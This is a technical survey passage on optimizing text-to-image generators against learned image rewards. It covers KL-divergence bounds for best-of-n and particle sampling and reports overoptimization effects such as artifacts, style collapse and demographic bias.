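# Overoptimization and KL divergence in best-of-n search, guided sampling and reinforcement learning on image rewards

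## Image rewards, KL divergence and overoptimization

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Developers train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned images, but imitation alone does not always produce the pictures people want. Researchers therefore add a second model, an image reward, which scores each picture as an estimate of how much people would like it. To get higher scores, they can keep the best of several pictures, steer each picture while it forms, or retrain the generator's weights. All three methods shift the output away from that of the original generator, called the base model. A moderate shift often improves the pictures, but past some point the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse, which is called overoptimization. Researchers usually measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler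 (KL) divergence.

### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. In diffusion training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a network learns to remove the noise. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computation, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*.

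To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and works back to a finished image, $x_0$. At each step the network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and predicts the clean one, $\hat{x}_0(x_t)$. The sampler goes only part of the way toward that prediction and then adds a little fresh noise. In the form that Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give for images, with the coefficients abbreviated, a step is

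$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t \hat{x}_0(x_t) + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$. Coarse structure comes first and detail later, a pattern that Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat as characteristic of the whole family. It has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to score a picture before it is finished. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, scored the predicted clean image along a 40-step run. Up to step 15 every candidate scored low, and only from about step 30 could they reliably tell good candidates from bad.

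The formula above describes a stochastic sampler. Each step draws new noise, so two runs from the same $x_T$ end in different images. A deterministic sampler drops the term $\sigma_t z_t$ and adjusts the rest, so that $x_T$ alone determines the image. DDIM, a popular sampler, is deterministic when its setting η is 0 and stochastic when η is above 0, as Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. Deterministic samplers solve an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and stochastic samplers solve a stochastic one (SDE), but in the ideal case both produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. According to *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025), deterministic samplers are attractive because they need far fewer steps and produce the same image every time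 from the same starting noise. Flow models normally sample deterministically, but *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) shows how to convert a flow model's ODE into an equivalent SDE. The choice of sampler matters for measuring divergence because a stochastic sampler has a probability distribution at every step, which one can compare with the base model's, while a deterministic sampler has randomness only at the start.

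### Four image rewards

The LAION aesthetic score is the simplest of the rewards in common use. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, built it to pick attractive images out of a web-scale collection. The score predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). It comes from a linear model applied to the output of CLIP, an OpenAI network that represents images and texts as lists of numbers. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that about 60% of the training images are photographs from an online contest, 34% are early AI pictures and 6% are logos. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI pictures.

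The prompt is not an input to this score, so an attractive landscape scores the same whether the user asked for a landscape or a bicycle. The score also favors a narrow range of styles. Taylor and colleagues ran it over a large set of paintings, and 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with only one of 762 Picassos. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) adds that the score is too high for anime and casual snapshots, and attributes this to training data from AI-art communities. Such data make up only a third of the total, so they can be at most part of the explanation.

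The other three rewards take both the prompt and the image as input and are trained on human comparisons of images. Training fits a score $r$ using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses image A over image B with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only differences between scores matter in this model, so a gain of 0.1 on one reward can't be compared with a gain of 0.1 on another.

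Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic* by fine-tuning a version of CLIP on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users of a web app, who typed prompts and chose between two images. PickScore agreed with the user on 70.5% of held-out choices, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for both the aesthetic score and random guessing (with ties counted). The team noticed that PickScore sometimes scores a prettier image above one that is more faithful to the prompt.

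For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, who made 798,090 choices among roughly 434,000 images. The team used ChatGPT to remove style words from user prompts and included ordinary photographs. *HPSv3* (2025) criticizes the dataset for lacking high-quality photographs, which leaves the top of the scale poorly anchored. A subtler weakness is that annotators agreed less when the images were closer in quality. Agreement was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against 1.4. Selecting among samples from a single model depends on close comparisons like the second.

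ImageReward uses BLIP, a different vision-language network. Xu and colleagues trained it on 136,892 expert comparisons over 8,878 prompts. Annotators rated alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. The model predicts about 65% of choices correctly, roughly the rate at which two annotators agree. The prompts come from DiffusionDB, a collection of real user prompts. Wu and colleagues found the name of one illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, in about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB.

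Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in face images by small amounts and rescored them. On generated faces, the aesthetic score was clearly higher for darker skin. On real photographs, the effect was much smaller and in the opposite direction. None of the four rewards behaved the same way on real faces as on generated ones, so auditing a reward on photographs is a weak guide to how it will affect a generator.

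### KL divergence

For a distribution $q$ of a method's outputs and a distribution $p$ of the base model's, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that for the prompt "a beach" the base model gives daylight half the time and sunset half the time, and that the reward is 1 for sunset and 0 for daylight. Someone draws two images and keeps the better one. Sunset now has probability 3/4, and the divergence is

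$$0.75 \log\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \log\frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.304 - 0.173 = 0.131 \text{ nats}.$$

A method that always produces a sunset has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the base model, which is the maximum in this example. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-outcome case to show that the divergence of best-of-n stays under log 2 however many samples one draws. KL divergence is larger when a method often produces something the base model rarely does. If the base model produced a sunset only once in a thousand images, a method that always produced one would have a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9 nats.

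KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions; reversing them in the first example gives 0.144. It also does not measure image quality. If the base model gives sunsets and six-fingered hands the same probability, equal shifts toward either give the same divergence.

The image-level KL compares the distributions of finished images, while the path KL compares the distributions of whole denoising trajectories. The path KL is always at least as large as the image-level KL, because two methods can reach the same images through different trajectories. It is often easier to compute, because with a stochastic sampler it is a sum of one term per denoising step, whereas the probability of a finished image is hard to obtain.

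### The objective and the tilted distribution

The standard way to state the trade-off is to look for the distribution $p$ that maximizes expected reward minus α times the divergence from the base model:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}).$$

The solution is the tilted distribution, the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

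$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, put $p_\alpha$ into the objective, which then becomes $\alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\alpha)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $p = p_\alpha$. It follows that no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward, since it would then beat $p_\alpha$ on the objective. A large α keeps the output near the base model, and a small one concentrates it on the highest-scoring images.

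In the beach example, the tilted distribution gives sunset a probability of 3/4 when α is 1/log 3, about 0.91. Keeping the better of two images gives the same distribution, and so the same KL divergence of 0.131 nats, though this isn't obvious from the settings "2" and "0.91". With real images, the two methods no longer match exactly. Notation also varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write β for α and Tang and colleagues write λ, but in *VaLoP* (2026), a recent guidance method, λ multiplies the reward and so corresponds to 1/α.

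A sampler could in principle hit the tilted distribution exactly. Uehara and colleagues show that it would have to reweight each denoising step by $e^{v(x_{t-1})/\alpha}$, where

$$v(x_t) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha} \mid x_t\right]$$

is the soft value, a forecast of the final reward from a half-finished image. Nobody has the exact forecast, so practical methods approximate it or do without.

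Six families of methods recur in the literature. Best-of-n draws n images from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Particle sampling, or sequential Monte Carlo, denoises several candidates together, repeatedly copying promising ones and dropping others. Gradient guidance adds the gradient of a predicted reward to each denoising step. Noise optimization adjusts the sampler's input noise until the resulting image scores well. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights to make denoising steps that led to high scores more likely, and it needs only the scores, not their gradients. Reward backpropagation, used in DRaFT and AlignProp, also changes the weights, but by differentiating the reward through the sampler. Tang and colleagues give the objective of its basic form as expected reward with no KL term, so its target is not the tilted distribution.

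### Overoptimization and its forms

Overoptimization occurs when the optimized reward rises while what it is meant to measure gets worse. Many papers call this reward hacking, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines that term in much the same way. The damage takes several forms, which need not occur together.

Artifacts are structural errors in an image. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on an HPS reward, an object detector, a prompt-matching model and a combination of rewards. Under every one they found artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53% and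 the aesthetic score in 42%, which is below chance. Training on HPS still raised Janus-Pro's realism on a separate benchmark from 0.355 to 0.452, so artifacts can become more common while an average score improves. Janus-Pro generates images token by token rather than by denoising, but the test of the rewards does not depend on that.

Saturation here means that outputs converge on one style, background or lighting. The HPS-trained model drifted toward vibrant backgrounds and striking colors, and the colors were often literally oversaturated too.

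Loss of diversity means that the range of images for a single prompt narrows. At the extreme, every starting noise leads to the same high-scoring picture. The loss can also be selective. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied noise optimization to images of people, using prompts that did not mention race. After optimization toward HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labeled as White more than 80% of the images that had originally shown Black subjects.

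An image drifts from the prompt when it leaves out something the user asked for or adds something they didn't. Hong and colleagues found that compositional correctness fell as the HPS score rose. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing PickScore raised the rate of sexualized or otherwise unsafe images by 19% on average for female subjects and 7% for male subjects.

How much a method overoptimizes depends on how strongly it optimizes the reward, which is reported in different units for different methods. One team may report best-of-64, another 16 particles, a third a guidance strength of 5 and a fourth 2,000 training steps. Even within one method, the same number can mean different things. *VaLoP* notes that guidance strength needs tuning for each reward. Comparing methods at the same reward score does not show how far each moved from the original model to reach it. Work on language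 models customarily plots expected reward against KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues describe. For best-of-n, n alone gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n nats. For the other methods, researchers have to work out the KL divergence at each setting. They then have to test whether methods with the same KL divergence do the same amount of damage, using rewards and diversity measures that played no part in the optimization.

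## Calculating the KL divergence of best-of-n selection

Best-of-n is the easiest method to analyze because its n draws are independent and only the order of their scores affects the choice. Its KL divergence can be calculated from n without knowing the probability of any particular image. For most other methods, finding these probabilities is the main obstacle. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), whose *CoDe* method repeats the selection at intervals during denoising, consider KL divergence between image distributions intractable. They instead report FID, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, but use the formula below as an upper bound for best-of-n.

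### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, let $u$ be an image's reward quantile, the share of the base model's images that score no higher. If scores never tie, the quantile of a single draw from the base model is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile of at most $u$ only when all n draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Differentiating this gives the density of the best draw's quantile, $n u^{n-1}$.

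Selection does not favor one image over another with the same score, so the density of each image changes by the same factor as the density of its quantile:

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = n\,u(x)^{n-1}.$$

At n = 16, the very best images become 16 times as likely, images at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and images at the median about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected images:

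$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$, by integration by parts.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring one fresh base image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

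The last column is the win rate of best-of-n against one fresh image from the base model. It equals $n/(n+1)$ because each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the top score. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is the highest win rate best-of-n can have when a tie counts as half a win.

When n is large, each doubling of n adds a little under 0.7 nats to the KL divergence, so the number of images required grows exponentially with the divergence. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 images for every one kept.

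Rescaling the reward without changing the order of the images leaves the divergence at a given n unchanged. Replacing the aesthetic score with PickScore also leaves it unchanged, although different images are selected. The divergence is also the same for every prompt, so averaging over a prompt set requires no adjustment.

Best-of-n selects images after denoising, so the probability of a whole trajectory changes by the same factor as the probability of its final image. The path KL therefore equals the image-level KL. For methods that intervene during denoising, the path KL is generally larger than the image-level KL, so comparing their path KL with the best-of-n values in the table above makes best-of-n look closer to the base model, relative to them, than it is.

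### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Papers on language models had long treated this upper bound as the exact value. In the beach example, sunset has probability $1 - 2^{-n}$ after selection. At n = 2, the true divergence is 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. At n = 1,024, the formula gives 5.93, although the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.693.

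The discrepancy comes from ties. Suppose a group of images has the same score, and that a share $a$ of the base model's images score lower and a share $b$ score the same or lower. Selection returns an image from the group with probability $b^n - a^n$, which multiplies the probability of each image in the group by $(b^n - a^n)/(b-a)$. This factor is the average of $n u^{n-1}$ over the range from $a$ to $b$. Averaging evens out the changes in probability, which can only lower the divergence.

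Beirami and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the gap for models with finitely many outcomes, each with its own reward. The gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome. With a million equally likely outcomes, this upper bound is 0.0005 nats at n = 16 and 0.13 at n = 256. If the top outcome has base probability ε, the gap eventually grows without limit, like log(nε). The formula is therefore accurate while duplicates are rare among the n draws and increasingly wrong once the best outcome appears often. With a Gemma language model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers, it was already loose at about n = 20.

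They also propose an estimator for intermediate cases. Let ε be the base probability of the outcome that selection returned, and let $s = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ be the chance that n draws include it. The estimate is

$$d_n(\varepsilon) = s \log\frac{s}{\varepsilon} + (1-s)\left[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right].$$

This estimate treats the returned outcome as the best one possible and assumes there are no ties among the others. In the beach example at n = 2, it gives 0.179 nats, between the true value of 0.131 and the formula's 0.193. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the formula. They also conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials but is unproved. The estimate can vary a lot from one selection to the next when a very rare outcome has the highest reward.

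For images, ε should be the share of base images that have the winner's score, since images with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. Scoring a sample of images from the base model gives an estimate of this share. If the share is close to zero, the estimator reduces to log n − (n−1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to continuous outputs, such as images, and to rewards that give different outputs the same score. The proof starts with random numbers drawn from an exponential distribution. The KL divergence of the largest of n such numbers from a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. A fixed function converts these numbers into rewards, and a second step, which may be random, converts the rewards into outputs. Neither step can increase the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality, so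 the KL divergence of best-of-n outputs from ordinary samples is at most log n − (n−1)/n.

Mroueh also gives conditions for equality in an infinite output space: the reward's distribution must be continuous and strictly increasing, and no two outputs may have the same reward. The last condition is too strict for images, because many possible images have an aesthetic score of, say, 6.1. The derivation above requires only that two independent draws have zero probability of tying. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) obtains the same factor, $n u^{n-1}$, under that condition. The aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all output real numbers, so the formula is in practice exact for them. The likeliest exception is coarse rounding. Near 0.27, a typical HPSv2 score, neighboring values in the 16-bit bfloat16 format are about 0.002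 apart, so with hundreds of candidates, several may share the top value.

Pass/fail rewards are quite different. Suppose an object detector checks whether an image contains two dogs, and a share $p$ of the base model's images pass. Best-of-n returns a passing image with probability $s = 1-(1-p)^n$, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = s\log\frac{s}{p} + (n-1)(1-p)^n\log(1-p) \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

The inequality holds because the second term is never positive and $s$ is at most 1. With $p = 0.2$ the limit is 1.61 nats. The divergence is 1.44 nats at n = 16 and very close to the limit by n = 256, where the formula for continuous rewards gives 4.55, nearly three times too high. Once the samples almost always include a passing image, drawing more has little effect, because the choice among passing images is random.

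A reward with only a few grades behaves like a series of such steps. Another example by Beirami and colleagues has five outcomes, where the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off at about log 4, or 1.39 nats, while selection keeps returning the best of the four common outcomes. It climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare outcome begins to appear. It ends near log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. A grader that rates images from 1 to 5 and almost never gives a 5 would produce a similar curve.

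Some systems draw images one at a time and stop at the first that reaches a threshold. If a share $w$ of base images reaches it, Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is exactly log(1/w) and the average number of draws is 1/w. Someone who doesn't know $w$ can estimate the divergence from the number of draws $M$ in each run, by averaging $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$ over many runs. A run that stops at the fifth draw contributes 2.08 nats.

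For the same average number of draws, a threshold moves the output further from the base model than best-of-n does. With an average of 16 draws, the threshold rule has a divergence of 2.77 nats and a win rate of 96.9% against a base image, while best-of-16 has 1.84 nats and 94.1%. Raising $w$ until the threshold rule's divergence is also 1.84 nats lowers its win rate to 92.0%. The threshold rule is therefore better when computing time is scarce, and best-of-n is better for staying near the base model.

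### A limit on every defect

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is never larger than n, so selection cannot make any image more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the KL divergence, which is an average and can be small even when some rare images become far more likely.

Take a defect, such as a six-fingered hand, that appears in a share $q$ of the base model's images. The selected image can have the defect only if at least one of the n candidates has it. The probability of a defective result is therefore at most

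$$1-(1-q)^n \le nq.$$

The argument holds for any reward, with or without ties, and for any other rule for choosing among n independent draws. If a defect occurs once in 1,000 images, it can appear in at most 1.6% of selected images at n = 16, 23% at n = 256 and 64% at n = 1,024. It reaches these rates only if the reward always ranks a defective image above every clean one.

At n = 256, best-of-n has a KL divergence of 4.55 nats. Another method with that divergence could raise the same defect from 0.1% to about 74% of its images, far more than best-of-n can, by moving probability to defective images without otherwise changing relative probabilities. Two methods with equal KL divergence can thus have very different worst cases. Mroueh's bounds on Rényi divergences also show how best-of-n limits the worst case. This family of divergences includes KL, and its higher orders give more weight to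 the largest increases in probability. As the order increases, the bounds for best-of-n rise from log n − (n−1)/n for KL toward log n, but never exceed it, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any single image by at most n.

How common a defect becomes depends on where defective images fall in the ranking. If they cluster around the 90th percentile, selection multiplies their frequency by about $n \cdot 0.9^{\,n-1}$. Their frequency peaks at 3.9 times the base rate at n = 9 or 10, falls to 3.3 times at n = 16, and is below a tenth of the base rate by n = 64. Images around the 99.9th percentile keep becoming more common until n is about 1,000. A test at n = 16 can therefore miss a flaw that dominates at n = 1,000, and a larger n can remove a flaw that a smaller n made worse. The experiments under "Results for best-of-n selection" test which flaws the rewards favor.

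The same limit applies to features people want. A composition that the base model produces once in 10,000 images can appear in at most 2.5% of results at n = 256, however high its reward.

Nothing similarly limits how much best-of-n can reduce the probability of low-scoring images. Mroueh gives the divergence in the reverse order, from the base model to best-of-n, as at most n − 1 − log n. This bound is 12.2 nats at n = 16 and about 249 at n = 256. It is large because best-of-n almost never selects images from the lower part of the ranking. If the reward ranks a legitimate style low, best-of-n can remove that style almost entirely while the usual KL divergence stays modest.

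### The gain in reward

The divergence depends only on n, but the gain in reward also depends on how the base model's scores are distributed. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the tilted distribution is also Gaussian, with the same standard deviation and a mean higher by σ²/α. Raising the mean by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2, so tilting with a divergence of KL nats raises the mean reward by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. The gain from best-of-n, also in standard deviations, is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws.

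| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n (standard deviations) | Gain from the tilted distribution at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 3.02 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 3.44 |

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n gains between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations less reward than the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution would need only 1.56 nats to match the gain that best-of-16 reaches at 1.84 nats.

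The tilted distribution and best-of-n differ mainly at the top of the scale. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the tilted distribution makes an image scoring four standard deviations above the mean about 340 times as likely as before, while best-of-16 makes it at most 16 times as likely. Part of the tilted distribution's extra reward therefore comes from extreme images, which are probably the rarest in the reward model's training data. It may be worth accepting a slightly lower average score to avoid them.

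No distribution has a higher average score than the tilted one at the same KL divergence, so the tilted distribution's column also gives an upper limit for steering and retraining. Mroueh proves that the same limit, a gain of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, holds whenever the base model's scores have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With somewhat heavier tails, the limit has an additional term proportional to the KL divergence.

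Singh and colleagues describe best-of-n as almost optimal in its trade-off between reward and divergence, and the table supports them for Gaussian scores. It does not follow that best-of-n samples from the tilted distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for rewards without ties, the two coincide only when

$$P(r \le \ell) = \exp\left(\frac{\ell - b}{\alpha(n-1)}\right) \quad \text{for } \ell \le b,$$

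which describes scores that pile up against a hard maximum $b$ and thin out exponentially below it. (The beach example escapes this condition because its scores tie.) They also prove that the two distributions grow alike for long sequences, but only when the total reward is a sum of local rewards along the sequence. An image reward that scores the finished picture as a whole has no such form.

Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it converges to the tilted distribution for that α as n grows. At a fixed n, it approaches ordinary best-of-n as α shrinks toward zero. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for any n, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most that of the tilted distribution with the same α, and they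 note that this also applies to diffusion models. Choosing α therefore sets a limit on the KL divergence, and the user can add candidates without exceeding it.

Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that requires only the scores. It is the average of $\sum_i \lambda_i \log(n\lambda_i)$ over many sets of candidates, where $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the selection probabilities within a set. A set of four candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 contributes 0.45 nats. The average is never more than log 2 above the divergence of the tilted distribution. The exact formula is better for ordinary best-of-n, where the winner has probability 1 and the bound becomes log n, which is nearly 1 nat too high at large n.

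### How many images a high aesthetic score would take

These results help estimate how far selection alone could raise a score. Suppose the goal is to raise the mean LAION aesthetic score by 1.82 points, from 5.40 to 7.22, the figures in an experiment described under "Results at matched aesthetic scores". Whether selection could achieve this depends on how many standard deviations the gain represents, measured among images for a single prompt, because selection chooses only among those.

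Published tables seldom give the per-prompt standard deviation. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) lists an aesthetic score of 6.22 ± 0.92 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, but the spread appears to cover images for many different prompts. Some of it comes from differences between prompts, such as a mountain lake scoring higher than a parking lot, which selection can't change. Using 0.92 would suggest that 26 images are enough. The calculation below instead uses per-prompt standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.35, which are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

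| Assumed per-prompt standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain in standard deviations | 3.64 | 5.20 |
| n if scores are Gaussian | about 4,300 | about 5.8 million |
| KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | 7.4 | 14.6 |
| Lowest KL divergence of any method (nats) | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| n if scores are exponential | about 58 | about 280 |

At one second per image, selecting a single picture takes a little over an hour with 4,300 images and 67 days with 5.8 million. Lowering the assumed spread by less than a third multiplies the number of images needed by more than 1,000. If scores are Gaussian with a spread in this range, a method that reaches 7.22 has a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n at any n that people normally use. The fourth row shows that this would be true even of the most efficient method possible.

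Real scores may not be Gaussian, however, and this far above the mean, the shape of the upper tail matters most. The last row uses an exponential distribution, which has a much heavier upper tail, with the same mean and standard deviation. A few dozen or a few hundred images are then enough, and the divergence of best-of-n falls to 3.1 and 4.6 nats. The tail could also be lighter than a Gaussian's. If the base model never produces an image above 7 for some prompt, no n will bring that prompt to 7.22, because best-of-n can only return images that the base model generates.

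A researcher can avoid assuming a shape by scoring a pool of N images per prompt from the base model. With the scores in ascending order, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$, an unbiased estimate of the mean score of best-of-n, for any n up to N, is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, r_{(i)}.$$

Each weight is the chance that the image in position $i$ is the best of n images chosen at random from the pool. A pool of 1,000 images per prompt gives the curve up to n = 1,000, although the estimate is noisy when n is close to 1,000 because it then depends on a few top images. For n larger than the pool size N, the estimate again requires an assumption about the tail.

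## Bounding the divergence of particle-based sampling

Best-of-n finishes every image before comparing them, so at n = 64 nearly all the computing time goes into discarded images. Particle sampling does some of the selection earlier, dropping and copying its K candidates, called particles, while they are still noisy. Its KL divergence therefore depends on how often it selects as well as on K.

### One run, step by step

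Suppose K = 4, the reward is ImageReward and α is 0.1. Each particle starts from its own random noise, and the run then repeats four operations until the images are finished:

1. Propose: each particle takes some denoising steps, with fresh noise at every step.
2. Predict: the network predicts the clean image from the noisy one, and the reward model scores the prediction. Call this score $\hat r(x_t)$.
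3. Weight: at the first selection, a particle's weight is $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$. At later ones it is $e^{(\hat r_{\text{new}} - \hat r_{\text{old}})/\alpha}$, so the weights along a trajectory multiply to $e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}$, the factor in the tilted distribution.
4. Resample: the sampler draws four particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

If the predicted scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the probabilities are 70%, 26%, 3.5% and 0.5%. On average the sampler makes 2.8 copies of the first particle and one of the second, and the other two usually disappear.

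Copies become different images only because later steps add fresh noise. With a deterministic sampler, they would stay identical, and the output would always be one of the K images determined by the starting noises.

If every weight before the final step is 1, the sampler selects only once, among the finished images. This makes it soft best-of-n, or ordinary best-of-n if the selection is greedy.

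### Counting selections

When particles move only by the base model's own steps, a short argument limits the divergence. Take any set of trajectories, and let P be the average probability, over the K particles, that a particle's trajectory is in the set just before a selection. A selected particle can be in the set only if at least one of the K candidates is, which has probability at most KP. The next denoising steps are the base model's, so they leave the ratio to the base model's probabilities unchanged. Each selection therefore makes a trajectory at most K times as likely as before, and m selections make it at most $K^m$ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so

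$$\mathrm{KL} \le m \log K.$$

This limits the path KL and therefore the image-level KL. One selection among four candidates adds at most 1.39 nats, and five such selections add at most 6.93.

The limit on defects weakens just as quickly. With K = 4 and m = 5, the worst-case factor $K^m$ is 1,024, the same as for best-of-1,024, although the run takes only about as much computing as best-of-4. A defect that occurs in one in 1,000 base images can appear in at most 0.4% of best-of-4 results, but the bound for the particle sampler does not rule out the defect appearing in every result.

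A stricter bound holds when all candidates continue from the same noisy image and the sampler keeps only the best. Beirami and colleagues call this blockwise best-of-n and list denoising as one of its uses. The n continuations are independent draws from the base model given the image kept so far, so each selection adds at most log n − (n−1)/n to the KL divergence, and the total is at most that amount times the number of blocks. With four candidates and five blocks, the bound is 3.18 nats, less than half the looser bound of 6.93. The argument does not apply to particles in an ordinary run, because they have different, sometimes partly shared, histories and so are not independent draws from one state. Both bounds become too large to be useful if the sampler selects very often. For example, the bound for blockwise selection among four candidates at each of 100 steps is 64 nats.

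When resampling draws each particle independently, as in the example, the weights from actual runs give a tighter bound. Each ancestor of the returned image held some share W of the total weight at the selection it survived. The sum of log(KW) over these ancestors, averaged over many runs, is an upper bound on the path KL. This follows from comparing the actual run with a reference run in which the returned trajectory comes from the base model and occupies a random place among the K particles. Each selection multiplies the likelihood of the actual run relative to the reference run by KW, and ignoring the other particles can only lower the divergence. In the example, an ancestor with a 70% share adds 1.03 nats and one with a 26% share adds 0.03. A greedy final choice adds log K.

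All these figures are for a single returned image. If a run returns all K particles, they may be near-copies of one another, and the divergence of a single image does not measure that loss of variety.

### The target's divergence and the sampler's

As K grows, the output approaches the tilted distribution, whose divergence from the base model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[r]}{\alpha} - \log Z.$$

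The target distribution's KL divergence from the base model depends on α and the reward but not on the number of particles K. If the base model's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this divergence is σ²/(2α²), which is 8 nats when α is a quarter of σ. A run with four particles and five selections cannot reach this target, because its divergence is at most 6.93 nats. Reaching 8 nats would take at least 5 particles with five selections, or at least 2,981 with a single selection at the end. These are minimum requirements and may be far from enough, but they show why selecting during sampling can take so much less computation.

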